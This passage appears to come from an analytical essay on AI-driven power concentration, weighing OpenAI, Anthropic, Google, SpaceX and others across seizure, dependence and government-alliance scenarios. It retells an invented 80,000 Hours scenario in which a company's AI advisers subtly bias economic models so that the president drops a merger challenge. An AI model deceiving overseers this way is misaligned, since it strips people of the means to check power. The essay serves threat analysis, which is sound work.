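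Both labs are also getting much richer. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares jumped on the first day of trading, briefly valuing it above $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any listing until 2027, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports.

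Going public makes a company publish its accounts, its main contracts and the risks it sees. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's dependence on Google comes from Anthropic's filing. But going public does not give new shareholders control when the founders keep most of the votes. Those shareholders may also push the company towards more risk if they punish it for growing slowly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, treated a quarter in which Anthropic grew roughly 47% as a slowdown.

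A lab that owned its data centres would be free of one of the best restraints on it, because no cloud company could switch it off. Competition authorities might welcome such a lab as a competitor to the cloud companies. That competition would probably lower prices, but fewer outsiders would be able to stop the lab in an emergency.

### How 80,000 Hours and the AI Now Institute weigh the actors

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, worries about any organisation that has the best AI, whether a company or a government, and does not rank large technology companies against specialised labs. It considers three routes to extreme power: seizing an institution, becoming rich enough to bypass it, and confusing the people who might object.

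Its main example combines all three. In this invented scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government fears China, so it merges the country's AI projects under a council, where Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the security systems and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the president gives up. Those models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, and nobody outside the company has AI good enough to detect the bias.

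The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of the AI industry, focuses on the large technology companies. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It treats OpenAI as an extension of Microsoft's power and Anthropic as backed by Amazon and Google. The institute argues that cloud owners gain from the labs' dependence on them and may profit from the data centre boom even if AI disappoints.

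The two organisations disagree most about what future AI will be able to do. 80,000 Hours thinks superintelligent systems may arrive within a decade and could very quickly change who holds power. The AI Now Institute calls artificial general intelligence a mythology that serves the companies selling it, and wants people to look at present harms in workplaces, public services and immigration enforcement.

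Events since 2025 have partly supported each of them. Anthropic's second-quarter profit is hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's claim that AI had no profitable uses and none in sight. The institute's doubts about how far AI would progress also look much weaker now. But it was right that the labs would remain tied to large companies, as Anthropic's computing commitments show.

80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. The AI Now Institute instead sees public control mainly as a way to limit companies, though it also criticises how governments use AI. 80,000 Hours has the better argument here, because a rule that lets officials inspect or direct the best models is safe only if someone can restrain those officials.

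Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours article and co-wrote the Forethought one, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it might seem. Neither organisation can point to a case of anyone using AI to seize a country. The AI Now Institute has more evidence because its concerns are about things that have already happened, but that does not make the larger danger less likely.

### Which companies are most dangerous in three scenarios

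Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe extreme concentration as someone gaining power through AI, using it to disempower most people, and making the result very hard to reverse. A lab may be best placed to gain power quickly, while a large company or a state is better placed to make it last. The rankings below are rough judgements based on evidence as of late 2026.

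| Scenario | Most dangerous first | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure through a capability lead | OpenAI and Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta | Google comes first if research depends mainly on computing power |
| Gradual dependence | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI comes first if personal agents replace search, apps and office software |
| Alliance with the US government | SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead if the government merges AI development into one project |

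OpenAI and Anthropic pose the greatest risk of a sudden seizure of power because they have leading models, small leadership groups and a strong focus on automating AI research. The public evidence doesn't clearly show which of the two poses the greater risk. OpenAI used more computing power in 2025, but Anthropic has since rented much more and now has higher revenue.

The ranking of companies by risk depends on what limits AI research once AI does most of it. If better ideas are enough, the developer with the best model could get far ahead of its rivals using rented chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, Google's reserve of chips should put it ahead. SpaceX would rise sharply in the ranking if Grok became the leading model, because Musk would have to persuade the fewest people to go along with him. If progress stays gradual, rivals will catch up before any company can use its lead,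 which makes this scenario the least likely of the three.

Stead and Hobbs add that control can change hands instantly if someone hacks a system or a government takes it by force. In that case, the company with the best model may be the victim, and a lab with weak security could be more dangerous than one with ambitious leaders.

Google poses the greatest risk of gradual dependence because people, businesses and rival labs all rely on it, often in more than one layer. Microsoft and Amazon come next because their customers would need years to switch providers. Each company can raise prices, favour its own models or change what an assistant recommends, and no single step would look like a seizure of power. 80,000 Hours describes a later stage in which AI companies provide most of a government's tax revenue, so officials have less financial reason to care about citizens than about those companies.

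If models stay interchangeable, OpenAI and Anthropic will find it hard to make customers depend on them. But an agent that knows someone's history and holds the passwords to their accounts may be harder to replace than a search engine. If so, OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, would be a greater concern than Amazon.

SpaceX ranks first for risk from an alliance with a government because the US government depends on its rockets and satellites, the Pentagon already uses Grok, and one person can commit the whole company to one. Google has the broadest combination of models, classified cloud services and users. Anthropic ranks last because the government has excluded it from military work and its leaders have shown they will refuse some demands.

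Much of this order depends on personal and political relationships, which can change faster than contracts. Musk's quarrel with President Trump in 2025 nearly changed it. A national AI project would matter more, because the government would want the best models and the people who build them, and it could use money or legal force to overcome a lab's reluctance. Under such a project, officials might pose a greater danger than any of the companies. China's government already has that kind of authority over Huawei and Alibaba, so in an alliance with the government, those companies would have much less say in how it used their AI.
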